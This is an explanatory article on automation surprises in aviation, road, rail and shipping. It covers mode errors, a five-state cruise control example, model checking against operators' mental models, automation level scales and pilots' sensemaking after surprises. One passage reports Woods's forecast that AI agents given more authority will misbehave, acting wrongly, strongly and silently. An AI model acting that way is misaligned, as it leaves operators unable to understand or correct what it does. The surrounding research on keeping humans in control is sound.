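# Automation surprises in transport: how operators make sense of them, how organisations learn from them, and what keeps humans in control

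## What is an automation surprise?

An automation surprise occurs when an automated system does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator expected. The idea came from research on airline cockpits, but it applies wherever a person supervises a machine that steers, brakes or navigates by itself, which now includes cars, ships and trains.

*Models of Automation Surprise* (De Boer and Dekker, 2017) quotes an example from a survey of Dutch airline pilots. An aircraft is already on its approach to the runway when the crew programs a different approach into the flight management system, the computer that holds the route. The autopilot is in lateral navigation, a mode in which it steers along whatever route the computer holds. (A mode is a setting that determines how an automated system behaves and interprets the operator's inputs.) The aircraft may already have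 passed the point where the new approach starts, so it can turn round and fly back there. The pilot who reported this knew why it happens, but added that for "a fraction of a second you are still surprised".

Nothing in that cockpit had broken. The pilot presumably thought of the new approach as a change to the route ahead, but in the computer it was a new list of points, and the autopilot started with the first.

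De Boer and Dekker define an automation surprise as the end result of a deviation between what the crew expected and what the system did, which the crew discovers only when they notice strange behaviour. By then the consequences may already be serious. Woods and Sarter's 1998 report to NASA on years of cockpit research, *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, found that crews generally noticed the mismatch when the aircraft flew past the point where it should have started down, or through the altitude where it should have levelled off, rather than from their displays. The delay matters as much as the mismatch because it leaves the crew less time to correct the problem.

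By this definition, whether an event is a surprise also depends on the person. The same turn would not surprise someone who had seen it happen the week before, and an engineer who examined only the aircraft, without asking what the crew expected it to do, would find nothing to report.

### Failures, mode errors and startle

Automation surprise is easily confused with three related ideas. The first is technical failure, in which a component stops working. If a pump breaks and a warning light identifies it, the crew understands what the automation is doing. When the aircraft turns back in lateral navigation, nothing has broken, but the crew is puzzled by the automation. Woods and Sarter showed designers evidence of such problems, and some replied that the system had "performed as designed", which was often true. The difference is harder for pilots to see. Those in the Dutch survey frequently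 attributed their surprise to a malfunction. De Boer and Dekker take this as a sign that the pilots had not understood the system, but an anonymous questionnaire cannot establish whether the pilots misunderstood the system or it malfunctioned.

A mode error is an input that would be right in one mode, made while the system is in another. For example, a pilot might turn a dial to set an angle of descent while the autopilot is set to use the number as a rate of descent. A mode error can lead to a surprise, but not if the crew catches it before the aircraft responds. Many surprises involve no wrong input, because some systems can change mode without an immediately preceding command (an indirect mode change).

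Startle is a reflex triggered by a sudden stimulus, such as a loud bang. It can accompany a surprise and make it worse, but a surprise can also occur without it. When an aircraft fails to begin its descent, for example, there may be no sudden stimulus, and the crew may take some time to feel that anything is wrong.

### From the cockpit to other transport

Earl Wiener, who studied the automated cockpits of the 1980s, published a list of pilots' questions in 1989, which Woods and Sarter later extended from their own interviews. The best known is "What is it doing now?" Others include "How did I get into this mode?" and the complaint "Stop interrupting me while I am busy." Wiener also described a trap called clumsy automation. Unusual or fast-moving situations demand more monitoring, communication and attention from the crew. If the computer also takes effort to operate, most of that effort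 is needed when the crew is busiest.

Sarter, Woods and Billings published a handbook chapter, *Automation surprises*, in 1997, and Woods and Sarter built on it in a report the following year. They had talked to pilots and instructors, run surveys, collected incident reports and watched crews in simulators. Until then, people who reviewed this type of accident tended to blame either the crew (human error) or the equipment (too much automation). Woods and Sarter proposed that the coordination between the two breaks down. The remedy depends on the diagnosis. People who blame the crew order more training and people who blame the equipment want some of it removed, but a coordination problem calls for changes to displays, procedures and training together. Woods and Sarter also saw the same patterns in studies of physicians using computer-based equipment in critical care, which is some reason to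 think the problem is not limited to aircraft.

Nearly thirty years after Wiener's list, De Boer and Dekker could still use the question "What is it doing now?" in a questionnaire to help pilots recall automation surprises, and most of the 200 respondents reported one.

The idea was extended to other transport later, and with less evidence. *Improving Safety by Learning from Automation in Transport Systems* (Hoem, Johnsen and colleagues, 2021) compares experience from sea, air, rail and road. Aviation had decades of experience, but most of the autonomous ship projects reviewed were at an early stage, and nobody was systematically collecting data on failures in the Norwegian ferry trials. The wider comparison also includes people other than operators. Of 21 accidents reported in 2017 with Google's self-driving cars, 19 were rear-end collisions at junctions with traffic lights. Hoem and colleagues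 attribute them to ordinary drivers who misread the automated car, for instance by expecting it to carry on through a yellow light. Those drivers were not operating anything automated, so these cases fall outside the definition above, but they involve the same mismatch between what a person expected and what a machine did.

### Supervising a machine

All of these cases involve supervisory control, a division of labour in which the operator sets a goal (an altitude, a speed, a route), the automation does the continuous work of reaching it, and the operator watches and steps in when something is wrong. A pilot flying by hand feels each correction because the pilot makes it, but a supervising pilot has to infer what the aircraft is about to do, which requires two things.

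Operators use a mental model, their understanding of how the automation works, to predict what it will do. They also rely on feedback, the displays, sounds and movements that show what the automation is doing now and what it is set to do next. Woods and Sarter concluded that the potential for surprise is greatest when the automation acts without an instruction immediately beforehand, the user's mental model has gaps, and feedback about present and future behaviour is weak. Pilots described the problem of weak feedback by saying, "Unless you stare at it, changes can creep in."

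The Dutch pilot was still surprised, but only for a fraction of a second, because the pilot's mental model was good enough to explain the turn immediately. A colleague who did not know how lateral navigation treats a newly loaded approach would have had to work out why the aircraft was turning, at low altitude and during one of the busier parts of the flight.

The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that supervising automation is no easier than flying. Her paper "Ironies of Automation" observes that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the human operator's contribution becomes. The automation takes the routine work, leaving the operator to check that it is working correctly and deal with whatever it cannot handle. Both tasks take skill. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), an article on the safety researcher Sidney Dekker's website, retells the argument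 that unskilled supervisors would not know what they were looking at or looking for, and would be useless if they had to take over. But the automation also takes away the daily practice through which people acquire and keep that skill. Fifteen years after Bainbridge, Woods and Sarter's data indicated that each new kind of automation gave crews more to know. Yet they found airlines under pressure to cut training time, in the belief that buying more automation meant spending less on expertise.

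### Who does what

Vehicles differ in how much supervision they need from a person, and standards bodies describe these differences with numbered scales. The road levels below come from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), the current edition of the scale maintained by the engineers' association SAE International. The ship degrees come from *Autonomous shipping*, a web page of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping. The rail grades follow Hoem and colleagues. The table has no row for airliners because pilots on board supervise throughout, whichever modes are on.

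| Level | What the automation does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Road, Level 0 | No sustained driving | The driver drives |
| Road, Levels 1 and 2 | Supports steering or speed (Level 1), or both (Level 2) | The driver supervises continually and intervenes when needed |
| Road, Level 3 | Drives under defined conditions | A human must drive after an alert or an evident vehicle malfunction |
| Road, Level 4 | Drives under defined conditions | No human driving needed to mitigate risk |
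| Road, Level 5 | Drives in all conditions in which humans can | No human driving needed |
| Rail, Grade 1 | No automated train operation | A driver in the cab drives |
| Rail, Grade 2 | Controls the train's movements | A driver in the cab observes, and stops the train in a hazard |
| Rail, Grade 3 | Runs the train with no driver in the cab | Operating staff ride on board |
| Rail, Grade 4 | Runs the train unattended | No operating staff on board |
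| Ship, Degree 1 | Automates some processes and supports decisions | Seafarers on board operate the ship, ready to take control |
| Ship, Degree 2 | Allows control from another location | People elsewhere operate the ship; seafarers on board can take over |
| Ship, Degree 3 | Allows control from another location | People elsewhere operate the ship; no seafarers on board |
| Ship, Degree 4 | Makes decisions and acts by itself | No role in the definition |

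The numbers are not equivalent across the rows. Rail Grade 4 is a much easier problem than Level 4 on a city street because barriers and tunnels keep other traffic off the track. The middle degrees for ships describe where people are, so someone ashore could steer a Degree 3 ship by hand from port to port with hardly any automation.

SAE changed its wording for the levels of driving automation in September 2026. The previous edition, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), called Level 2 "Partial Driving Automation" and Level 3 "Conditional Driving Automation". These names describe the machine and don't tell drivers what they are supposed to do. The new short descriptions state the human's role, though SAE warns that they are only descriptions and that the binding definitions are longer. SAE Update (2022) had already included a chart stating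 that, at the lower levels, the person in the driver's seat is driving even with feet off the pedals and hands not steering.

The boundary between Levels 2 and 3 matters most for surprises, and the 2021 review by Hoem and colleagues is unreliable on it. Their simplified table shows the human monitoring all the time at Level 3. Under SAE's wording, the human must supervise continually at Levels 1 and 2, but at Level 3 has to respond only to an alert or an obvious malfunction. A person who is allowed to look away until the alert sounds may know almost nothing about the situation when it does. The level applies to the feature in use rather than to the car, so a driver's duties can change several times on one trip.

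All such scales can show who should be watching, but not whether anyone is. SAE defines each level by the role the design expects of the human, whatever the human actually does. In its own example, a driver who uses adaptive cruise control, a Level 1 feature, without watching the road still has the role of driver but is neglecting it.

A system at the top of an automation scale can still have staff on board. Singapore introduced driverless metro trains in 2003, monitored from a control centre. Hoem and colleagues report that by 2018 the operators had put staff back on most of these trains to improve reliability. A driver on board could assess a fault immediately, without the delay of sending someone to the train.

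For ships, more detailed descriptions are already replacing the numbered degrees, which IMO drew up for a review of its existing rules. In May 2026 IMO adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2026), which instead defines "modes of operation" by whether the ship is autonomous or remotely operated and whether people are on board. A ship may change mode between phases of a voyage. For each mode, the operator's plan has to identify which functions are autonomous or remote, which human or software agent performs them, who or what supervises them, and from where. These details are more useful for predicting a surprise than a single number for the whole ship. The Code is voluntary for now, but according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), a mandatory version should follow by July 2030 and enter into force in 2032.

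IMO also requires every such ship to have a human master, in every mode, with the means to intervene when necessary. The NUS Centre for International Law, in *A new international Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, sees an apparent contradiction, since the same Code defines autonomous functions as ones that work without human intervention. The requirement and the definition are compatible on paper, because a function can run by itself while a person keeps the power to override it. But no definition can settle whether a person who has taken no part in the ship's decisions for hours can use that power well.

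### Making sense and keeping control

An operator who asks "What is it doing now?" is beginning what researchers call sensemaking. This is the continuing process of fitting observations to an explanation and changing the explanation when it no longer fits.

Meaningful human control is the requirement that humans, and not machines alone, remain in control of, and responsible for, safety-critical outcomes. Hoem and colleagues took the phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons, where people worried that a machine might do harm for which no human could properly be held responsible. The definition of the phrase is still disputed.

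The two ideas come from different literatures, one psychological and the other mostly ethical and legal, but in transport each is of little use without the other. A person who cannot work out what a machine is doing may be unable to control the outcome, even with the controls in hand. Suppose a ship's master sits in an office ashore, with full legal responsibility and a working override, and the ship begins a turn the master did not expect. It might be avoiding a fishing boat the master has not noticed, or it might be following a bad position signal towards the rocks. Overriding would be a mistake in the first case and the only hope of avoiding the rocks in the second, and having an override does not help the master tell which case it is.

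## How can automation that works as designed surprise its operator?

A Boeing 737 was cruising at 29,000 feet with its descent programmed and its autopilot and autothrottle (the automatic control of engine power) engaged. It flew level past the point where the descent should have begun. By the time the crew worked out why, the airspeed had dropped from 280 knots to 190. They started the descent themselves, and the computer commanded a rate of 6,000 feet a minute to return to the planned path. That caused an air traffic control alert and took the aircraft to its maximum speed.

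In one incident that pilots described to Sarter and Woods (1993, *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*), an aircraft failed to start its descent at the point marked on the display because the flight management system still held an old cruise altitude. The crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet and did not change the entry when controllers told them to level off at 29,000. Nothing had broken, but all three conditions that Woods and Sarter later linked to surprises were present. The descent was supposed to start automatically, without a command at that moment. The crew's mental model had a gap, since they did not connect the old altitude entry with the later descent. Feedback was also weak, because the display still marked the descent point and the crew found out that the aircraft would not descend there only by flying past it.

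Automatic mode changes, gaps in the pilot's mental model and busy displays make each other worse. A pilot who presses a button knows a change is coming and looks for the result. When the aircraft changes mode because it has reached a certain altitude or speed, the pilot has no such prompt and must predict the change and check the right display at the right time. That takes a good mental model of the automation. A pilot whose model has a gap has no reason to look and can easily miss a new mode label on a busy display.

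Pilots learn from experience only if they can see what the automation did, and Sarter and Woods argue that poor displays limit pilots' ability to correct their mental model of it over time. The situations that would expose a mistake are also rare, and pilots can avoid many of them by using only the few modes they know well. So a pilot might fly for years with a wrong idea of how a mode works.

### What airline pilots knew

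The evidence for this account comes from three studies of pilots and the Boeing 737-300, an early airliner with a computerised "glass" cockpit. Sarter and Woods first sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline and received 135 replies. Two thirds of respondents agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% that it still had modes and features they did not understand. These percentages are a poor guide to pilots in general because so few replied, and pilots with surprises to report may have been more likely to do so.

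The largest group of reports concerned vertical navigation, the mode in which the computer manages climbs and descents. Many of those pilots could not picture the path the computer had calculated. Another 28 reports concerned mode changes that nobody had commanded. Typically, a pilot had selected a fixed rate of climb or descent, the airspeed moved out of the permitted range, and the system switched to another mode to correct the speed. This could change the rate of climb or descent dramatically.

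For the second study, Sarter watched ten crews in 15 simulator sessions as they learned to fly the aircraft. They picked up the standard procedures quickly, but in the later sessions many still had trouble with anything unusual. A pilot might show what psychologists call inert knowledge, for example by correctly describing what the autothrottle does during a normal takeoff but failing to apply this to a takeoff that had to be abandoned.

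The third study was an experiment in which twenty pilots, one at a time, flew an hour-long simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. The researchers included many of the kinds of problems that the first two studies had found. Fourteen of the pilots already flew the 737-300 for the airline and averaged about 1,000 hours in glass cockpits. The other six were finishing their training.

Just before takeoff, the researchers asked each pilot how to abandon the takeoff at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle pushes the throttle levers forward again after the pilot pulls them back, unless the pilot disconnects it. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left out disconnecting it. Of the four who included this step, one thought it was standard procedure and did not know its purpose. Near the end of the flight, the researchers cut the simulated radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway.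 A warning flag appeared only on a standby instrument. On the main display, which the pilots were looking at, some symbols disappeared, and some pilots took several minutes to notice.

Experienced pilots did much better than the trainees on only three of the tasks. One participant said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

The experiment cannot show how often such gaps cause trouble on an ordinary flight, because the researchers designed it to expose them. Most of the pilots handled routine tasks without difficulty. Pilots are also more likely to make a mistake when describing an abandoned takeoff than when performing one, because a pilot who felt the levers move might hold them back by hand, as two participants said they would. But the result of the test with missing symbols is hard to dismiss, because it measured what pilots noticed rather than what they could recite.

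### Mode errors and indirect mode changes

Even a television remote control can cause a mode error. *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) describes a remote that operates a television, a video recorder, a stereo and a cable box. A viewer presses the button for the video recorder and starts a film. When the phone rings, the viewer presses "mute", but nothing happens because the remote is still in video recorder mode and "mute" is a television command. The remote has no display and its buttons do not stay down, so viewers have to remember which mode button they pressed last.

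Sarter and Woods point out that early research on mode errors dealt with devices such as word processors, which did nothing until the user acted. When automation changes mode without a direct command (an indirect mode change), the operator can make an error without doing anything, by failing to notice the change and step in.

The crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore in 1990 falls somewhere between the two. As Sarter and Woods reconstruct it, the pilot selected a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude selected earlier. Usually, the pilot would also have had to pull the altitude knob to change the mode, but this close to the earlier target, the selection alone activated a mode called "open descent". In this mode the engines go to idle, the aircraft keeps up its speed by descending, and any altitude limits programmed earlier no longer apply. Ten seconds before impact,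 the crew discovered what had happened, but with the engines at idle it was too late to recover.

The change followed an input from the pilot, but knowing which knob to turn was not enough to predict what the aircraft would do. The effect of the input also depended on how close the aircraft was to the old altitude, and Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did not realise this.

### A cruise control with five states

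The same problem can occur in a much simpler machine. Asaf Degani, one of the two researchers who described the remote control, was driving in slow highway traffic on a rainy night and set the cruise control to 40 miles per hour. When the rain stopped and the traffic sped up, he pressed the gas pedal and drove at 60 for about ten miles. By then he had forgotten about the cruise control. His exit ramp ran downhill, then uphill to a curve at a busy intersection, and he took his foot off the pedal to slow down. When his speed fell just below 40, the cruise control accelerated the car into the intersection, and he lost control of it. No other cars were there.

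Andre and Degani describe the car and driver together as a system with five states:

| State | Who controls the speed | What the driver sees | Events that lead to another state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Off | Driver | Switch at "off" | Switch on: to 2 |
| 2. On, no speed set | Driver | Switch at "on" | Press "set speed": to 5 |
| 3. On, speed stored, not engaged | Driver | Switch at "on" | Press "resume": to 5 |
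| 4. Engaged, but driver overriding it with the gas pedal | Driver | Switch at "on" | Car slows to the set speed: to 5. Brake: to 3 |
| 5. Active | Cruise control | Switch at "on" | Press gas pedal: to 4. Brake: to 3 |

Switching the system off returns it to state 1 from any state. Every change in the table requires the driver to act at that moment, except the change from state 4 to state 5, which happens when the car has slowed down enough.

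Degani went from state 1 to 2, then to 5 when he set the speed, then to 4 when he pressed the gas pedal. A second driver who had switched the cruise control on but never set a speed would be in state 2. If both are doing 60 with a foot on the pedal, their dashboards look the same. When they lift their feet, the second driver's car keeps slowing down, while Degani's slows to 40 and then starts to hold that speed. Neither driver can tell from the dashboard which of the two will happen.

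In general, this kind of fault occurs when two states of a machine look the same on the operator's display but the same action has different results in each, so the operator cannot tell from the display what the action will do. *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems* (Moses and Shamo, 2013) builds on the same idea using a formal logic of knowledge. In its model, an operator can distinguish two situations only if the information available to them differs. For instance, a driver whose brake-fluid warning light is off cannot tell whether the fluid is leaking slowly or not at all.

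A better mental model would not have helped. Andre and Degani stress that even a driver who knows the whole table by heart cannot see whether the car is in state 2 or state 4. They assume that the driver has no memory of earlier actions. This is a strict assumption, because Degani had set the speed himself and could have predicted the jolt if he had remembered doing so. But after ten miles he had forgotten, and a light showing that the cruise control was engaged would have made remembering unnecessary.

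### How a computer can search for surprises

A person can find the ambiguity in a five-state diagram by looking at it, but an airliner's automation has too many combinations of modes for that. Researchers therefore use model checking, in which a program searches the states that a system can reach. Rushby's *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* applies it to two descriptions together, one of the machine and one of the operator's mental model. Each description consists of a finite list of states and the events that lead from one to another. The program looks for sequences of events after which the two descriptions no longer match.

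Suppose a driver has a simpler model of the cruise control than the one in the table. The driver thinks that either the car or the driver controls the speed, that "set speed" and "resume" hand control to the car, and that pressing either pedal takes it back for good. The program starts both the table's model and the driver's model with the cruise control off. It applies every possible event to both, records each resulting pair of states, and checks whether the two states match on who controls the speed. It repeats this from each new pair until it finds no more. Because the table's model has five states and the driver's has two, there can be at most ten pairs.

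After the driver switches on the cruise control, sets the speed and presses the gas pedal, the machine is in state 4, and the driver is in control in both models. Then the driver releases the pedal and the car slows to the set speed. The machine moves to state 5, but in the driver's model the driver is still in control. The program has found a surprise and the exact steps that lead to it. Rushby notes that this shows where to consider changing the design, the training material or the procedures. Here, the manufacturer might make the gas pedal cancel the cruise control, or explain in the manual that it does not.

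The check depends heavily on the second model. If the analyst copies it from the manual, the two models may agree perfectly, and the program will find nothing wrong even if half of all drivers believe something else. Moses and Shamo observe that a mental model grows with use and may come to include unproven, perhaps incorrect, beliefs. Their analysis also assumes that the display is clear enough for the operator to take in, which was not true for the pilots who missed the vanished symbols. The program can test only the events in the models, so it will miss a surprise caused by a faulty sensor if nobody included that fault.

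To find out what operators believe, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, gave 202 airline pilots written descriptions of aircraft that had behaved unexpectedly although the automation was working properly, and asked for the cause. They could use 178 of the questionnaires. In the easiest case, an aircraft turning towards the runway overshot the radio beam it was meant to follow, which can also happen when a pilot flies by hand. For this case, 83% of pilots gave only acceptable explanations. About half did so for a case rather like Bangalore, in which a pilot selected a new altitude just as the aircraft was about to level off at the old one, and the aircraft kept climbing. Only 21% did so for a case in which an aircraft failed to meet the altitude restrictions in a properly programmed descent, where the computer's calculations are hidden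 from the pilot.

Flying experience made no measurable difference, although the captains had spent over four times as many hours in automated aircraft as the first officers. This is hard to reconcile with the 1993 questionnaire, in which only 11% of pilots who had flown a glass cockpit before said there were modes they did not understand, compared with 54% of those who had not. The 11% comes from a group of only 19 pilots, so the difference may be smaller than it looks. Another possible explanation is that experience teaches pilots what the automation usually does but not why, and they mistake this familiarity for understanding.

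### Sorting the causes

Pilots' own actions seem at first to cause most surprises. Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, searched a year of reports by airline crews to the US Aviation Safety Reporting System and found 234 in which the automation had surprised the crew. In the 213 reports where they could identify the trigger, it was the pilots' actions in 66%, the automated flight system in 16%, other aircraft systems in 8%, and the weather or other outside conditions in 7%.

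But in 52% of the cases that pilots triggered, they were trying to follow an instruction from air traffic control, and in another 20% they were dealing with an equipment problem. The crew who flew past their point of descent would belong in the first group, because a controller had changed their cruising altitude. An analyst who records only the last thing a person did will attribute such a case to pilot error. Starting from the controller's instruction might also lead the analyst to ask why following it left an old number in the computer. The figures for equipment are less certain, because crews often reported a fault to the maintenance staff but rarely said what the staff had found.

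A different classification follows the problem through the stages of the automation. In *Controlled Flight into Stall (CFIS)*, Sherry and Mauro studied 19 accidents in which structurally and mechanically sound airliners slowed down until they stalled, meaning that the wings no longer produced enough lift. *Functional Complexity Failures and Automation Surprises* (Sherry and Mauro, 2015), on the same type of accident, distinguishes the failure that starts the sequence (in a sensor, for instance), its effect on the automation (such as a change of mode) and the command that follows (such as a new thrust setting). Sherry and Mauro found no consistent pattern at any of these stages, and no single measure that would have dealt with all the accidents. They also found that the crews could not intervene effectively because the flight deck lacked the information and noticeable cues they needed.

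This supports the idea that weak feedback matters whatever else goes wrong, although accidents alone cannot show how many crews recovered despite equally poor information. In the later *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise*, Mauro names inadequate mental models and inadequate information about the automation as the two main causes, and warns that they need different remedies. Researchers have not settled on one classification scheme. *Framing Automation and Human Error*, by van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), proposes sorting failures into four classes by how people and automation interact, to complement an earlier scheme based on visible symptoms.

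### Wrong, strong and silent

In most of the cases so far, the operator misunderstood the machine. But a machine can also have a wrong model of the world, for example because a sensor gives a false reading. Its software may then respond exactly as its designers intended, but to a situation that does not exist. Woods (2025) traces this concern to the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1950 warning about "literal-minded" machines, which cannot detect whether their model of the world matches the world they are in.

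In 2024 Sidney Dekker and David Woods wrote that automation is dangerous when it is wrong, strong and silent. It is wrong when its actions do not suit the real situation, strong when it has the authority to carry them out, and silent when it gives people little sign of what it is doing. Automation that is wrong but weak is mostly a nuisance, since the operator can easily overrule it. In *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, Barshi, Degani and colleagues explain that the crews in the two accidents could not overcome the effects of a flight control system called MCAS.

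Nobody can guarantee that automation will never be wrong, and people often want it to be strong. Barshi (2024), in *In, On, and Out of the Loop*, therefore takes Dekker and Woods's argument as a call for designers to at least remove the silence. He wants systems to indicate their current state, any upcoming change, and any case in which the conditions for an expected change are missing. With an indication of that last kind, the 737 crew could have learned before the point of descent that the aircraft was not going to descend.

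A machine cannot warn its operator about a false reading it cannot detect. It can show which readings it is using and what it is about to do, but the operator still has to notice that these do not match the real situation, perhaps within seconds and while busy with something else.

### Automation without a list of modes

Engineers can list the states of a cruise control but not everything a neural network might do, because the network learns its behaviour from data and nobody writes down the rules. Barshi gives the example of airline dispatchers, who increasingly rely on such programs for flight plans that account for wind, aircraft weight, traffic, crew hours and many other things, but can see very little of how the program arrives at a plan.

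A car that has learned to steer from data would probably still have some conventional modes, such as off, ready and engaged, which engineers could check in the usual way. But it could also surprise its driver without changing mode, because two junctions that look the same to the driver might differ in some detail that changes what the network does. As with the cruise control, what looks like one situation can have two results, but here engineers have no diagram in which to find the problem and no obvious indicator light to add. Testers can compare the car's behaviour with drivers' predictions at many junctions. Each disagreement they find is useful, but unlike a complete search of a finite model, this testing cannot rule out others.

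Drivers would have to learn what such a car does mainly by using it, and a software update could make some of that knowledge out of date. Even conventional software can cause this problem. The airline in Sarter and Woods's survey was using three slightly different versions of the flight management software. Pilots sent in 54 reports about data entry, many of them because a format that one version accepted was invalid in another. The airline could have given its pilots a list of those differences, but engineers who retrain a network may not know all the situations in which its behaviour has changed.

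In a presentation to a Norwegian seminar in December 2025, Woods applied the argument about strong and wrong automation to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves. He expects them to misbehave as people delegate more authority to them, with larger consequences as they become more capable. His forecast does not cover how often operators will be surprised or whether they will cope. Better feedback should still help. A car can show its driver the path it is about to take even if it has no named modes, and a driver who sees that path bend towards the kerb has some warning. But the display may not show why the car is going there, and the driver may have to decide what to do before finding out.

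## How do operators make sense of a surprise?

Operators who have to act within seconds cannot wait for the true explanation. Karl Weick, the organisational theorist who introduced the idea of sensemaking in 1995, argued that people seldom have the whole picture, so they generally settle on an explanation that seems plausible and use it to decide what to look for and what to do. Rankin, Woltjer and Field (2016) apply this idea to airline pilots in *Sensemaking following surprise in the cockpit*. They consider it inconceivable that a pilot could understand every system of a modern airliner in detail. The pilots they interviewed wanted to know why the automation behaves as it does, but not every detail of how.

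For Weick, sensemaking starts when someone notices a gap between what they expected and what they observe, and it has no fixed end.

### From cues to an explanation

The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues broke this process into steps in their data/frame theory. The data are what a person notices, and the frame is their current explanation, which guides where they look next. A few striking cues suggest a frame, and the person then looks for more data, which either fit the frame or do not. People with different frames look for different things, so a farmer, a sailor and a meteorologist watching the same clouds will each look for the signs that matter to their work.

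One case that Rankin and colleagues collected shows how this can go wrong. An airliner was cruising and the captain had gone to the toilet when a fuel imbalance warning appeared. The first officer checked the tanks, saw a difference of 600 kilograms between left and right, and decided that fuel was leaking. This frame led the first officer straight to the fuel leak checklist. When the captain came back, the first officer presented the problem as a leak, and the captain accepted this. The checklist included steps to rule out other causes, but the pilots went through it looking for evidence of a leak and shut down a healthy engine.

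One tank was low, but after hours of flying the other still held as much fuel as before take-off. A leak could explain the low tank but not the unchanged level in the other. The real fault was damage to the cross-feed valve, the valve that lets an engine draw fuel from the opposite side.

According to the theory, the pilots could have responded in several ways if they had noticed the full tank. They could have questioned the frame by asking whether there was a leak. They could have preserved it, perhaps by deciding that the gauge on the full tank was broken. They could also have compared the leak with another explanation, such as the valve, and adopted that explanation instead. Rankin and colleagues say that the pilots actually elaborated the frame, which means adding new information to an explanation without changing it.

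Preserving a frame is often right, because a pilot who abandoned a sound explanation at every odd signal would be no safer than one who never abandoned any. Another crew heard a false warning that they had left the correct path down to the runway, while every instrument showed them exactly on it. It was daylight and they could see that their path was good, so they kept their original view of the situation and landed.

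Klein and colleagues found that experts reason the same way as novices but know more, so they have more frames to choose from and more quickly recognise the cue that rules one out.

### How this differs from situation awareness

Many accident reports say that a crew "lost situation awareness". Situation awareness, a term that the engineer Mica Endsley did most to define, is the state of perceiving what matters, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. Sensemaking is the process by which a person reaches that state or fails to.

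The two pilots with the fuel imbalance lacked situation awareness when they shut down the engine, but saying so doesn't explain how that happened, which an airline would need to know to prevent a repeat. Rankin and colleagues object that "loss" of situation awareness also suggests inattention. These pilots were paying close attention, but to the wrong things, because of what they already believed. Telling crews to be more aware would be of little use, but a checklist that makes them read out both tank quantities before touching an engine might help.

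Grading pilots on the state is also difficult in practice. Rankin and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Weber and others in which flight examiners disagreed widely when marking the same competencies, and disagreed most about situation awareness. To mark it, examiners would have had to guess what a pilot was thinking.

On the other hand, a state is easier to measure than a process. A researcher can stop a simulator, blank the screens, ask the pilot for the altitude, the active mode and the next turn, and mark the answers right or wrong. The two ideas are compatible. Sensemaking can't be measured this way because it is a process, so researchers who want to know whether it worked usually have to check the awareness it produced.

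### Twenty pilots and 48 surprises

Rankin and colleagues interviewed 20 pilots from several western European airlines for 50 to 90 minutes each. On average, the pilots were 49 years old and had nearly 11,000 flying hours, and 14 of them were instructors or examiners. They described recent situations that had surprised them, whether or not these were dangerous, and then discussed common sources of surprise and how they coped. The researchers transcribed the interviews, extracted 48 cases, labelled what the pilots did with their frames in each, and compared the cases. They identified nine kinds of difficulty and illustrated each with one case.

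| Difficulty | Example |
|---|---|
| No noticeable cue | A crew forgot to switch on the second autopilot for the approach. When they broke off the landing, the first autopilot disconnected, but the nose rose at first just as it would have done on autopilot |
| A disturbance that builds up unnoticed | In turbulence at cruising height, an autopilot can react so slowly that the aircraft leaves its permitted altitude within seconds |
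| Conflicting data | A warning told the crew that the airspeed sensors disagreed, but all the airspeed indicators matched |
| Getting stuck on one explanation | A first officer took a fuel imbalance for a leak |
| Sudden change | A captain meant to disconnect the autothrottle but pressed the go-around button, and the aircraft pitched up at full power |
| Gaps in knowledge of the system | A crew on the correct path heard a false warning, which came from an inaccurate air pressure report |
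| Competing goals | A captain who was flying the aircraft through turbulence began thinking about the cabin, and told the first officer to reduce speed when that was the captain's own job |
| Uncertainty | After take-off the autopilot kept disconnecting. The crew could not find out why, and turned back |
| Roles and communication | Four pilots and a technician disagreed about how to land with a nose wheel that had not retracted properly |

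The difficulty pilots reported most often was conflicting or excessive data. Rankin and colleagues report no other frequencies. They treat the cases as approximate accounts, which memory and professional pride may have altered, and use them to form hypotheses. The categories also overlap, since most cases involved some uncertainty. Several of the nine examples, including the nose wheel and the fuel valve, concern the aircraft in general and have little to do with automation.

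Pilots did two things that were missing from Klein's theory. Rankin and colleagues call the first rapid frame-switching. The crew whose captain pressed the wrong button knew what had happened, because the first officer saw the mistake and said so. But both pilots had been preparing to land, and they had to switch instantly to a climb, first automatic and then flown by hand. The first officer recalled that "switching the picture" took some time, during which the aircraft gained 600 or 700 feet. The second addition to the theory is abandoning the search for a frame, as the crew with the airspeed warning eventually did.

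### One crew's path round the loop

Rankin and colleagues adapted a model by Erik Hollnagel and David Woods to show how explanations and actions affect each other. In its simplest form, the model is a circle in which events change a person's frame, the frame shapes their actions, and the actions bring about new events. The adapted version has one circle for the pilot flying and one for the pilot monitoring. The aircraft, which both pilots observe and act on, links the two circles, as does the pilots' conversation. Each pilot also has an outer loop for anticipation, in which they plan and imagine what will happen next, forming the expectations that a surprise violates.

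The crew with the airspeed warning was descending early in the morning after a long flight. The first event was a spoken alert that the speed sensors disagreed, so the pilots checked their instruments, expecting to see different speeds. Both main indicators and the standby showed the same speed. This new event contradicted the alert, so the pilots adopted the frame that the warning system was malfunctioning and carried on.

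Then a light indicated that the wind shear warning system had failed, which a false airspeed alert did not explain. The pilots discussed it and compared what they could see, but found no explanation or checklist that fitted. While they were still looking, the autothrottle increased power and the aircraft began to climb. The outer loop mattered here because the pilots were expecting a descent, so the climb was clearly wrong.

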